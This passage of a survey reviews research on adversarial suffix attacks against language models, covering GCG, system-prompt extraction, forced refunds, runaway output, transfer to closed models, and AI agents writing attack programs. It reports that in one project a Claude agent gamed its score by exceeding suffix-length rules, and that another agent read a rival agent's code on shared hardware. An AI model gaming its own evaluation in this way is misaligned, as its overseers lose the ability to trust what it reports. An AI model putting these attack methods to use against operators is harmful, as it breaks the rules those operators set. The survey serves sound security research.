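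Later searches found attacks with low perplexity. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) uses a deliberately simple rule, that the model must never output the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary attack suffixes from natural prompts, but optimising against the filter produced attacks with perplexity well below that of natural prompts. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) have a median perplexity of 23, thousands of times lower than GCG's and within the range of harmless instructions. The failure to find such attacks in 2023 was therefore at least partly due to a weak optimiser.

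Text can have low perplexity and still be hard to read. *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) tested a filter that uses GPT-4o to rate a document's readability from 0 to 5. The filter caught documents from BEAST, a method that produces low-perplexity text, and rarely flagged real ones. It failed against documents from the paper's own search method, which aims for readable text. An attacker can't project text onto the set of readable or harmless-looking documents, because no formula defines either property. The attacker can instead add a score that stands in for the property to the objective, and hope that text which scores well also passes the defender's test.

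Adversarial images avoided this problem in Chameleon. Rando and colleagues found that prompts with their adversarial images had slightly lower average perplexity than prompts with harmless images, while GCG suffixes raised perplexity.

### Permitted characters

Geiping and colleagues ran searches that could use only certain kinds of token. In one task on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the attack had to make the model repeat its system prompt, although the prompt told it not to. In another, the attack had to make a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund, although its instructions were never to give one. A dash means they reported no figure for that combination.

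| Permitted tokens | Size of set | Possible 20-token strings | Repeating the system prompt | Promising a refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 25,420 | 10⁸⁸ | 69% and 73% | 100% in most runs, 91% in one |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 10⁷⁶ | 82% | – |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 10⁶⁴ | 80% | 10% |
| Chinese | 700 | 10⁵⁷ | 63% | – |
| Single characters | 94 | 10³⁹ | – | – |
| Invisible | 64 | 10³⁶ | – | – |
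| Stacked accent marks | 48 | 10³⁴ | – | – |

The percentages measure how much of the target text the model reproduced, averaged over 50 replies, so 80% doesn't mean that four attempts in five succeeded. Each figure comes from a single attack string found by a partly random search, so the gap between 73% and 80% is too small to show that punctuation works better than ASCII. But the results show that an attack on the system prompt can work without using any words.

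The refund attack, by contrast, succeeded only about 10% of the time when limited to punctuation and symbols, down from 100% in most ASCII runs. This may be because the model had to produce a particular English sentence, and the successful ASCII strings contained broken pieces of it. To repeat a system prompt, the model only has to copy text it has already received. This can't be the whole explanation, because a non-alphabetic string also forced the model to output a fixed series of numbers 100% of the time. Length may also have mattered, since the main numbers attack used 256 tokens and the main refund attack used 64.

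The optimiser had the most trouble with the smallest sets of allowed tokens. Geiping and colleagues wanted attacks made of invisible characters, or of letters with stacked accents, but current methods struggled to find realistic ones. They report similar trouble with a public challenge that allowed only emoji. Part of the difficulty may be that Llama 2 needs several tokens to represent one such character, so a search that replaces one token at a time can easily turn a valid character into an invalid one. The search space is also still large, since even 48 tokens allow about 10³⁴ strings of length 20.

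Restricting an attack to a limited set of characters can be useful to an attacker. One of the attacks consisted only of Chinese characters and made the model return a web address when a user asked for a translation. A Chinese speaker would recognise the text as nonsense, but someone who can't read Chinese might well paste it into a chatbot.

### One string for many contexts

A string that has to work in many contexts needs a low average loss over all of them, and replacing a token can lower the loss in one context but raise it in another. Testing every candidate in every context would take too much compute, so the search uses a sample. For the system-prompt attack, Geiping and colleagues used 16 prompts at a time and kept the sample fixed while comparing candidates, so that no candidate won by getting easier prompts. They then tested the finished string on prompts that the search had not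 used.

A string optimised in one context can overfit to it and work less well in others. *Claudini* includes attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safeguard classifier from OpenAI. Each method optimised a suffix for one harmful request, and the researchers tested that suffix on 40 others. The most successful published method reached a loss of 0.02 on its own request but 0.91 on the others, and succeeded in 48% of cases. The best method written by an AI agent had a higher loss on its own request (0.13) but a lower loss on the others (0.23), and succeeded in 80% of cases.

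Searching over more contexts helps up to a point. In the Chameleon study, GCG strings optimised for one request worked on 17.5% of new requests. Optimising for ten requests raised this to 50%, but optimising for twenty gave 46.3%. For images, using the version of the smooth network that kept some of its effect under normal rounding, the corresponding rates were 27.5%, 53.8% and 51.3%. Image inputs are continuous, but this made less difference here than one might expect.

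### When the search optimises the wrong thing

Even a search that meets every constraint can fail, because the loss only approximates what the attacker wants. Geiping and colleagues tried to stop a Llama 2 model from refusing by minimising the probability of a list of typical refusal messages. The search made those messages unlikely, but the model refused in Shakespearean English instead, telling one user "thou art but a scurvy knave".

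The attacker's objective is much clearer in image classification than in text. *Position* (2025), a paper on how hard these attacks are to study, describes the image objective as making the right label less likely while changing the picture as little as possible. With a language model, the attacker has to guess which words would lead to the forbidden answer. Rando and colleagues found that this guess greatly affects the success rate. Their pictures succeeded in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the version of their network, when they targeted only the word "Sure", and in 70% or 71% when the target also restated the request. Adding a penalty for refusals then lowered the rate to 44% with one version and 66% with the other.

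In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) kept the optimiser fixed and changed one other part of the attack at a time. They measured how well a suffix found for one request worked on 100 others, using Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. New loss formulas brought no consistent gain. But the median score rose by more than half when they replaced the usual target, an affirmative opening, with a reply from a jailbroken version of the same model. The usual target had limited the attack, probably because the model would rarely have chosen those words even when complying.

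The loss is still useful for comparing searches that have the same target. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked 14 optimisers by loss and then by the harmfulness of the replies, the rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The loss is less reliable for choosing the best string from one search. Nurlanov and colleagues kept the candidates from the whole search, generated full replies for 100 of them and had a classifier pick out the harmful ones. This accounted for most of the rise from 42% to 80% in their success rate on Llama 2. Some of that gain comes simply from trying 100 strings, but choosing a more diverse set also helped. In a validation test, taking all 100 from the lowest losses gave about 78%, while taking half from different stages of the search gave 86%.

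### A safe model or a weak search?

When a search fails under one of these constraints, either no working string exists or the search missed it. Nobody can check all 10³⁴ strings in the set of stacked accents, so it is not known whether any of them works.

When an attack fails even though researchers know a solution exists, the search is often at fault. Carlini and colleagues showed this for older optimisers, using tests they built by brute force. The random-target task in *Claudini* is a newer example. The attacker has 15 tokens to make a model output ten random tokens, and an instruction to repeat those ten is known to work. Yet even the best tuned version of a published method had about ten times the loss that a program written by an AI agent later reached. Only one agent, running on GPT-5.5, discovered that it could ask the model to repeat the tokens.

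Results on undefended models suggest the same. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that automated attacks typically succeed well under 100% of the time even on these models, and concludes that tests with such attacks make models look more robust than they are. According to *Position*, skilled people still outdo automated attacks on text partly because many successful attacks rely on personas or long conversations, which are hard to optimise automatically. Ben-Tov and Sharif add that standard benchmarks have been slow to adopt stronger attacks, which may create a false sense of security.

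Some failed searches may have had nothing to find. Carlini and colleagues inferred from the success of image attacks that harmful text inputs probably exist too, since a picture reaches the language model as a series of embeddings, much as text does. But a picture can produce embeddings that no token has. Text in a Llama-type model is limited to about 32,000 embeddings at each position, and perhaps no combination of them has the same effect.

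Jain and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the computation an attacker needs, because a defence that greatly increases it has some value even if it can be broken. On this view, a failed search is evidence of robustness against attackers with a certain computing budget. That evidence also depends on the search algorithm used. *Claudini* tested attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections, where the goal was only to make it output one chosen word. With the same computing budget, the best existing method succeeded in 82% of cases and the best new one in all of them.

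## Experiments on open models: what can be forced

An attacker who has downloaded a model can compute its gradients, test as many strings as time allows and discard every failure, all without being monitored. Experiments under these conditions show roughly the most that a given search method can get out of a given model. Early experiments tried to elicit harmful text, while later ones targeted refunds, secret instructions and the operator's computing budget. By 2026, AI agents were writing the search programs.

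### Harmful text

To test GCG, Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench, which has two parts. The first contains 500 harmful strings, including threats, profanity and false claims, averaging 16 tokens. An attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string, so this part tests how precisely an attacker can control the output. The second contains 500 harmful instructions, which are closer to what a real attacker would want. Here an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to follow the instruction.

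The team attacked two open models with seven billion weights each, Vicuna and the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained extensively for safety. They ran a separate search for each of the first 100 strings and each of the first 100 instructions. They then searched for one universal suffix using 25 instructions together, and tested it on 100 instructions not used in the search. For comparison, they ran AutoPrompt with the same number of rounds and candidates.

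| Test | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string, one search each | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Instruction, one search each | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| Universal suffix, the 25 instructions from the search | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| Universal suffix, 100 new instructions | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG with the instructions. GCG did better at forcing exact strings and on Llama 2, the better-defended model. Neither PEZ nor GBDA succeeded more than 11% of the time in any of these tests.

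On Llama 2, a single suffix for all requests succeeded more often (84%) than a hundred suffixes tailored to one request each (56%), which seems odd because a tailored suffix only has to work on one request. Luck may partly explain this, since the 56% is an average over a hundred searches, whereas the 84% depends on one search that might have given a quite different number if repeated. A tailored suffix may also fit its target opening so closely that the model produces the opening and then refuses, which is less likely for a suffix that has to work on 25 requests.

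The universal suffix is still the most informative result in the table. It worked on most of a hundred requests that the search had never used, so it can't have depended on the details of any one of them. Safety training had left Llama 2 with a weakness that the same suffix could exploit across many different requests.

Since GCG mostly combines older techniques, Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had built such an attack earlier. Their answer is partly that researchers had been attacking text classifiers. An attack on a classifier counts only if the altered text keeps its original meaning, so adding gibberish proves little. A jailbreak has no such requirement, because the model is supposed to refuse a harmful request whatever text is added to it.

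The success rates have held up less well. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on the same two models and on Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, using 50 AdvBench instructions chosen to avoid near-duplicates. The loosest of their three scoring methods counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences between replies. In the third, a larger language model rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The figures in brackets are for the same requests with no attack.

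| Scoring method | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 34% (0%) | 90% (30%) | 74% (8%) |
| Trained classifier | 4% (0%) | 36% (4%) | 24% (0%) |
| Specific and convincing | 18% (0%) | 34% (24%) | 28% (0%) |

The searches ran for 250 rounds instead of 500, the software picked tokens with some randomness, and the team says it did not set out to reproduce earlier scores, so this isn't a failed replication. But the gap between 4% and 34% on Llama 2 comes entirely from the scoring. The Vicuna figures also show why a test without the attack is necessary. By the third method, Vicuna gave a useful harmful answer to 24% of the requests without the suffix, so the suffix added only ten percentage points, or five requests out of 50.

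Without an attack, Llama 2 refused every request when each was sent once, but not when requests were repeated. Nguyen and colleagues sent it each unchanged request 100 times, at the default randomness of a common program for running open models, and every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase. For half of the requests, the model that rated the answers also classed at least one reply as a success. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. Chouldechova and colleagues had found much the same, but with highly random sampling rather than an ordinary setting.

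The 2023 experiments show that universal suffixes exist for these two models and that GCG finds them far more reliably than earlier methods did, but they don't show how often such a suffix produces a useful answer.

### Other goals

GCG does not require the target string to be harmful. Geiping and colleagues used it for a wide range of goals, mostly on the same seven-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. They included Meta's original system prompt, which Meta later withdrew because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Each search ran for 500 to 3,000 rounds. The percentages below again measure how much of the target text the model reproduced, averaged over 50 replies.

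**Repeating a hidden system prompt.** Many chatbot products consist of little more than a public model and a system prompt, so anyone who obtains the prompt can copy the product. Geiping and colleagues took a collection of system prompts and added an order never to reveal the instructions. The target output for each prompt was the prompt itself, so the search had to find a string that made the model copy whatever came first, rather than one that produced particular words. The best example they show scored 90% on prompts that the search had not used. Another string, designed to make the model repeat the prompt and also write a command for an imaginary email tool to send it to the attacker, scored 55%.

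**Promising a refund.** In this test, the model played a car dealer's customer-service chatbot. Its instructions were that all sales were final, its answers were legally binding on the company, and it must not give a refund whatever the complaint. A customer asked for a refund on a car and added 64 tokens of near-gibberish. In all 50 replies, the model offered a full refund and asked for the customer's bank details. The scenario is loosely based on a real dealership, where people tricked the chatbot by hand in 2023.

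**Ending a conversation.** A language model ends a reply by producing a special token, at which point the software stops generating text. Geiping and colleagues found strings of 16 tokens that made the model produce this token at once, whatever text came before, so the user got an empty reply. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it would halt an agent's work. They note that the same trick might help shut down an agent that had escaped its operator's control, if future systems have the same weakness.

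An attack can make a model generate very long replies, and operators pay for every token. Without an attack, the replies averaged 128 tokens and the longest of 50 had 178. With a 64-token attack made of ordinary words, they averaged 6,019 tokens, about 47 times as many, and the longest had 7,382. The search's only target was a short greeting repeated many times, but once the model had broken out of the normal chat format, it drifted into gibberish and didn't produce the token that ends a reply. Operators can easily counter this attack by capping the length of replies.

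The team also searched for strings that make the model refuse no matter what the user has asked. The strings they found were full of words for weapons and violent crime. Geiping and colleagues took this as evidence about Meta's private training data, which seems to have focused on concrete dangers such as guns and bombs. Someone who planted such a string in a document could presumably stop a chatbot from working on it.

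These goals widen the problem because safety training and safeguard classifiers mostly deal with harmful text, and neither a promise of a refund nor an empty reply contains anything harmful. Whether such an output is wrong depends on the business using the model, since some shops do give refunds. Developers cannot train a model against every output that some operator will want to forbid, so operators have to write their own rules into the system prompt. In the refund experiment, an attacker overrode such a rule.

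These attacks mainly hurt the operator, which loses money in the refund and runaway-output attacks and a trade secret in the system-prompt attack.

Filters that look for a harmful request in the user's message may also miss an attack because the request need not appear there. Geiping and colleagues found that the search can produce a string that makes the model answer a particular request, even though a human reader could not tell from the string what the request was.

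### How far these results go

Geiping and colleagues conclude from this that free text input allows "almost any outcome", and that operators should treat everything a model generates from user input as insecure. The advice is sound as engineering caution.

The evidence doesn't fully support the word "any", because the attacks scored lower on other models. The system-prompt attack reached 62% on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and 40% on a Vicuna model of the same size. The refund attack reached 80% on InternLM-20B and 41% on the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights. Larger models may be harder to control, but the team also put less effort into attacking them, since it ran most of its searches on the small model.

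The search failed completely on some goals. For example, the team tried to push the model's internal numbers past the largest value that a common computer format can hold, but the attack never got them that high. On a badly protected server, one such overflow could spoil the replies to every request the server was processing at the time.

Control over a reply can also be brief. In one experiment, the team forced several models to swear at the user. Some then objected to the language in their next sentence, apparently treating it as something the user had written. This doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only one sentence, such as a promise of a refund, but it does matter to one who needs several pages of accurate instructions.

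### Attack programs written by AI agents

People designed the search methods in both of these studies, but AI agents designed them in *Claudini*, the 2026 project mentioned earlier that tested 33 published methods. Each agent had the code of the published methods, a program that scored attacks and a fixed limit on computation for each attack. It read the results so far, wrote and ran a new search program, recorded the outcome and began again. The main runs used five data-centre graphics processors and ordinary subscriptions, which cost $200 for Claude Code and $20 for the service that ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

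One target was the safeguard classifier GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which reasons about a request before giving a verdict. The attack had to make it skip the reasoning and label a request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as harmless. In this test, the best agent-written program succeeded on 80% of new requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

An earlier version of *Claudini* reported lower figures, 40% for the agent's program and at most 10% for existing methods. The agent's score rose from 40% to 80% because a second run produced a stronger program. That doesn't explain why the older methods' score also rose, so the test or the treatment of those methods must have changed too. The agents' programs scored higher than existing methods in both versions, but the size of their lead depends on the set-up.

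The other target was Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. The researchers took 50 ordinary tasks, such as rewriting an email, and inserted into the material an instruction to print a particular word, followed by a 20-token suffix. On the version with 70 billion weights, the best programs from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time, while the best published method, after tuning, succeeded 82% of the time. On the version with eight billion weights, the two agents' programs reached 84% and 92%.

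The agents had developed these programs on other models, using strings of random tokens as targets, and had never worked on prompt injection. The programs are therefore better at searching in general and don't rely on a flaw peculiar to Meta-SecAlign. In 2023 Zou and colleagues asked whether developers could train such weaknesses away. Training did not protect this model from an attacker with the weights. The 82% matters as much as the 100%, because it means previously published methods could break the model most of the time.

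### Where the gains came from

The agents mostly merged published methods and adjusted settings, and most of the programs differed from an earlier one only in settings. Two agents running on different models, Claude and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination of two known methods. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse without the library of earlier methods, so its success depended heavily on earlier human research. The project's researchers regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. They note that the agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher would try out parts of an idea and study why it failed.

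Some agents did much better than others. On new random targets, the best programs from Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached losses of 0.24 and 0.26. GPT-5.5's best program, excluding its shortcut of putting the target into the input, reached 2.10. That was only slightly better than the strongest tuned method, which reached 2.45. GLM-5.1 did worse than that method, at 3.64.

The lead also varied with the model under attack. It was large on Qwen2.5-7B, which the agents had used to develop the programs, and on Llama-3-8B, which they had not used. Averaged over five models, the two best programs from Claude had a loss of 1.85, against 2.51 for the best tuned method. But on Llama-2-7B, one of the models GCG was first tested on three years earlier, a tuned version of plain GCG did better, with a loss of 3.05, while both programs had losses above 4.

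Some apparent progress was cheating. In the first run against the safeguard classifier, Claude ran out of legitimate improvements after about 95 versions. It then used suffixes longer than the rules allowed, hunted for lucky random starting points and started each search from the best suffix of the previous one. The recorded loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the suffixes did not work well on new requests. In another run, an agent from OpenAI found a Claude agent running on the same processors, read its programs and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point. Research that uses agents this way needs a final test that the agents can't influence.

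A separate project, *AutoRISE* (2026), suggests that the basic result doesn't depend on one set-up. Its coding agent wrote and revised attack programs that reached their targets through ordinary paid interfaces, without gradients. It beat the strongest existing method by 17 percentage points on standard targets, for $116 in fees. The agent did better when it could draw on a library than when it could only adjust settings, and better still when it could write whole programs.

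### What white-box success means for ordinary attackers

A successful search for an adversarial suffix shows that training made a behaviour unlikely without removing it. But someone who only wants harmful text from an open model on their own computer has a more direct method. Because they control the software as well as the input, they can write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue.

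*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tested three simple openings on the first 100 AdvBench instructions. At least one opening worked for 99% of the requests on Qwen3-8B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 22% on Gemma-7B. The openings required no search, and they improved on the paper's own GCG runs by up to 82 percentage points. Someone who has a copy of a model can also retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's machine. Because an attacker with a copy has these other options, GCG is mainly useful here as a measuring tool.

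Suffixes are more of a threat to the many companies that build products on open models. An attacker can download the same weights, search in private for as long as necessary, and then send the finished suffix to the product as an ordinary user. Most chat products don't let users write the model's replies, so attackers can't use that easier method.

To work on a live product, the string has to succeed under conditions that the experiments mostly left out. The attacker doesn't know the system prompt, though universal strings show that an attack can work without that knowledge. The product receives text, whereas *Claudini* fed its attacks on Meta-SecAlign to the model directly as tokens, and some of those tokens would change if the attack were sent as text. The company may also have added filters. Geiping and colleagues did not test their attacks on any live product.

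What the model knows also limits a forced answer. Geiping and colleagues remark that the smaller Llama 2 models are not very good at explaining how to build a bomb. The most capable models are mostly closed, so to attack one with this kind of search, an attacker has to run the search on a different model and hope that the resulting string also works on the target.

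## Do attacks found on open models work on closed ones?

In 2023, adversarial strings found using open models worked surprisingly well on closed ones. Later studies report different transfer rates, partly because they count different things. Gibberish suffixes have mostly worked poorly against newer closed models.

### How a transfer test works

Researchers run the search on one or more open models, called the source models. They choose the final string based on its results on those models, then send it unchanged to the target model with requests not used in the search. They also send those requests without the string, as a baseline.

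Ideally, the target model doesn't influence which string researchers choose. If they send it twenty strings and count a success when any of them works, they measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed, which is more often than a typical string would.

When an attack found on an open model fails on a closed one, it is hard to tell why. The company may have added filters or a hidden system prompt, or patched the model against known suffixes. For this reason, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports its results on closed models in an appendix and bases its conclusions on open ones.

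Searching on several models at once should help an attack transfer to a closed model. A replacement token may lower the loss on one model because of an accident of its training that probably won't recur in another. Adding up the losses of several models favours tokens that work on all of them, and the target is more likely to share whatever those models have in common. The source models should therefore differ from each other. When Nurlanov and colleagues added Llama 3 to the source models in their random search, their success rate on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.2% to 22.0%.

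An adversarial string can also overfit to a whole group of models. When Zou and colleagues ran one search on four models, success on closed models rose during the first half of the run and then fell, while the loss on the source models levelled off. An attacker who can't test on the target therefore can't tell from the loss when to stop the search.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues found two suffixes by searching on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third by adding two sizes of Guanaco to the search. They joined the three to make a fourth string, then tested the strings on five closed models with 388 requests.

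| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of the four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Adding Guanaco greatly increased success on Claude Instant and slightly reduced it on GPT-4. Each figure comes from only one or two suffixes, so some of this could be luck. The joined string did very well on GPT-3.5 (79.6%) but worse than the short suffixes on GPT-4 (24.2%), because GPT-4 often failed to interpret the input and replied with a request for clarification. The figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, are inflated because the team checked eight replies to each input and counted a single success as enough, which gave each request in the bottom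 row up to 32 chances.

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did badly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. That would make Vicuna partly a copy of the target, and researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer well between a model and its copy. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) later found support for this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They trained a source model only on the target's replies to harmless requests, and attacks found on that model then transferred better. A company can hardly stop customers from collecting harmless replies, so an attacker can build a better stand-in even when the weights are hidden.

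Copying can't be the whole explanation, because in later studies suffixes found on Llama 2 and Llama 3 also worked on GPT-3.5, and Meta did not build those models as copies of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 was easy to attack. In 2023, one of the researchers spent up to thirty seconds rewording each request that had failed against it, and nearly all the reworded requests worked.

Claude 2 resisted the automated attack almost completely, but the team got a harmful reply from it by adding a handwritten word game before the request. They thought a filter present in Claude's chat interface, but not in the developer interface, might have lowered their figures.

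### The dispute over universality

Meade and colleagues used 13 open models to test an impression many readers took from the 2023 paper, that a suffix found on one model would work on most others. They repeated the paper's searches on Vicuna and Guanaco, made three suffixes for each combination of source models, and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful replies.

Some suffixes transferred to some models, but the average rise was zero on the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. Developers had trained these three for safety using judgments about which of two replies is better, whereas models like Vicuna had learned only from examples of good replies. Suffixes didn't transfer between the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. Among closed models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

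Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, also found that ordinary GCG transfers weakly and that its results vary widely between runs. They searched for attacks on Llama 3 using 20 requests and tested them on 200. The average success rate across seven other models was 18.4%, ranging from 0.3% on Gemma to 46.8% on GPT-3.5. On Llama 3 itself, the average was 31.5% with a standard deviation of 27.6 points over three runs, so a single run is unreliable.

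Yang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the exact wording and formatting of the target string, because models differ in how they begin a reply. Llama 3, for example, often puts "Step 1" in bold after a blank line, and Llama 2 doesn't. A search on Llama 3 that requires particular formatting may therefore find a suffix that suits only Llama 3. Yang and colleagues put the desired opening into the input, so that any model had it to copy, and computed the loss only on the first few tokens. Together, these changes raised the average success rate from 18.4% to 50.3%. Most of the gain came from the first change, which alone raised the average to 44.8%. The second change alone lowered it to 14.1%.

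Huang, Shah and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper. They ran GCG on Llama 2 with one request at a time and found that some of the resulting suffixes were universal, although the search did not optimise for this. The best of 50 suffixes worked on 92% of all their harmful requests. Others from the same 50 worked on 86% of requests on Mistral, 56% on Vicuna and 50% on GPT-3.5.

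Differences in how each team chose its strings explain most of the conflict. Meade and colleagues took the suffix with the lowest loss from each search and averaged the results over three searches. Huang and colleagues reported the best of 50. If one suffix in ten transfers widely, a set of 50 would contain at least one such suffix more than 99% of the time, while a set of three would contain none 73% of the time. The two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same search method.

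Meade and colleagues claimed that GCG doesn't find transferable suffixes reliably (in most runs) and that the suffixes don't transfer consistently (to most other models). They did not claim that transferable suffixes don't exist. The choice of target models also matters, because Huang and colleagues' figures for ordinary GCG cover transfer to Mistral, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but not to Gemma or Starling.

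For security, the best of 50 matters more, since an attacker needs only one string that works. But the attacker has to find out which one it is, and sending dozens of strange inputs to a closed model may attract attention. The average is more useful for researchers comparing search methods.

The disagreement over GPT-4 is harder to settle.

| Attack | Source models | What the rate counts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
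|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, ordinary GCG | Llama 3 | Average of three runs | 46.8% | 5.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, revised | Llama 3 | Average of three runs | 72.2% | 13.5% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | Several open models | Up to 20 strings per request | 82.9% | 22.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, revised | Llama 3 | Universal suffixes | 86% | 36% |

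Zou et al. tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and told OpenAI about their results before publishing. Yang et al. and Nurlanov et al. used a version from November 2023, which OpenAI may have trained against suffixes like Zou et al.'s. The teams also judged success differently. Zou et al. counted any reasonable attempt to comply, which GPT-4 made for 8% of requests even without an attack. The later teams mostly used trained classifiers that check whether the reply is actually harmful.

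Huang and colleagues' revised attack adds a loss term that targets the model's tendency to refuse. In the workshop paper, it reached a transfer rate of 22% on GPT-4o. The full version, *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025), reports 76% on the same model, 48% on o1-preview and 66% on o3-mini. The last two are OpenAI models that reason before answering. The increase on GPT-4o must come from changes to the attack or the test, so a single transfer rate is a poor measure of the target's robustness.

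### Newer closed models

Much of the recent research still tests attacks on old models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 with one suffix found on Vicuna, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. *SALSA* (November 2026) trained a generator on suffixes found on three families of open models and reached 99% on GPT-3.5. Almost every attack works on GPT-3.5, so these high rates are weak evidence that the attacks would work on models people use now.

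The clearest test on later models is *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which used GCG to optimise prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and then sent them to seven other models. It counted only tasks where the attack had already worked on Qwen3-4B. The success rate was 24% to 30% on a much larger Qwen model, but below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7% for universal strings. The injections were optimised on a single small model, so optimising them on several varied models might work better.

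Even a small change to a model can stop a suffix from working. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that worked well on open models failed every time on versions of the same models given light further training. The paper proposes a defence, so its training may not be typical of how companies customise open models.

Readable attacks seem to transfer better. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) evolved simulated conversations against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed the 40 most harmful ones word for word on closed models. They succeeded at high rates on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two Claude models were much more resistant, with average success rates of 16.2% and 6.2%. GPT-5 is also from OpenAI, so the Gemini result is better evidence of transfer between unrelated models. gpt-oss-120b also judged the responses, and as a judge it may have the same blind spots that the conversations had evolved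 to exploit.

This fits the idea that a gibberish suffix depends on quirks of the models it was optimised on, while a persuasive scenario relies on the ability to follow a conversation, which all capable models learn. It could also be that companies have trained their models more heavily against gibberish.

A low attack success rate on a closed model may reflect the filters around the model more than the model itself. The attack in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), which uses coherent text as prompts, succeeded 46.67% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 18.67% on GPT-5, where most of the older attacks tested for comparison scored zero. In many failed attempts on closed models, the model began to write the harmful answer and a separate filter cut it off.

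Scoring attacks has also become harder. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an August 2026 interview, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI discussed why checking for an agreeable opening no longer works. OpenAI now trains its models to respond helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part, so a request about explosives may get a friendly opening and then a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. A study that counted this reply as a successful attack would overstate how well attacks transfer.

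Researchers at Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security, still describe transfer as a real route of attack. The summary of CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* says Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, explained how jailbreaks found on small open models "transferred straight to frontier systems". The summary gives no models, dates or success rates. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 GCG paper, so he may have been describing its original result rather than a new one.

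None of these tests covers the newest closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Neon. But its attacks come from public competitions, so these figures don't measure transfer from open models.

### Open weights as help to attackers and defenders

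Transfer is one argument against releasing weights, because it lets an attacker use an open model to prepare an attack on a closed one in private. With open weights, someone can also train a stand-in for the closed model on its replies, as Angell and colleagues did.

The counterargument is that defenders also need access to open models. Zou and colleagues found the weakness on open models and warned the companies before publishing. Open access also let Meade and colleagues show that the first claims were too broad. They tested 13 models that anyone can download, and no company can change a downloaded copy without telling the researchers. Transfer can also serve as a defence. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) studies whether small models can screen prompts for a larger one, on the grounds that a jailbreak aimed at the large model often affects the small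 ones too.

Closed models can also be poor tools for security work. In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 Latent Space interview, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter said that frontier models often refuse to help attack other models, even for testing. *SEC536*, from the security training organisation SANS, describes a similar problem during an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Closed models refused to analyse the logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so the responders ran an open model on their own machines.

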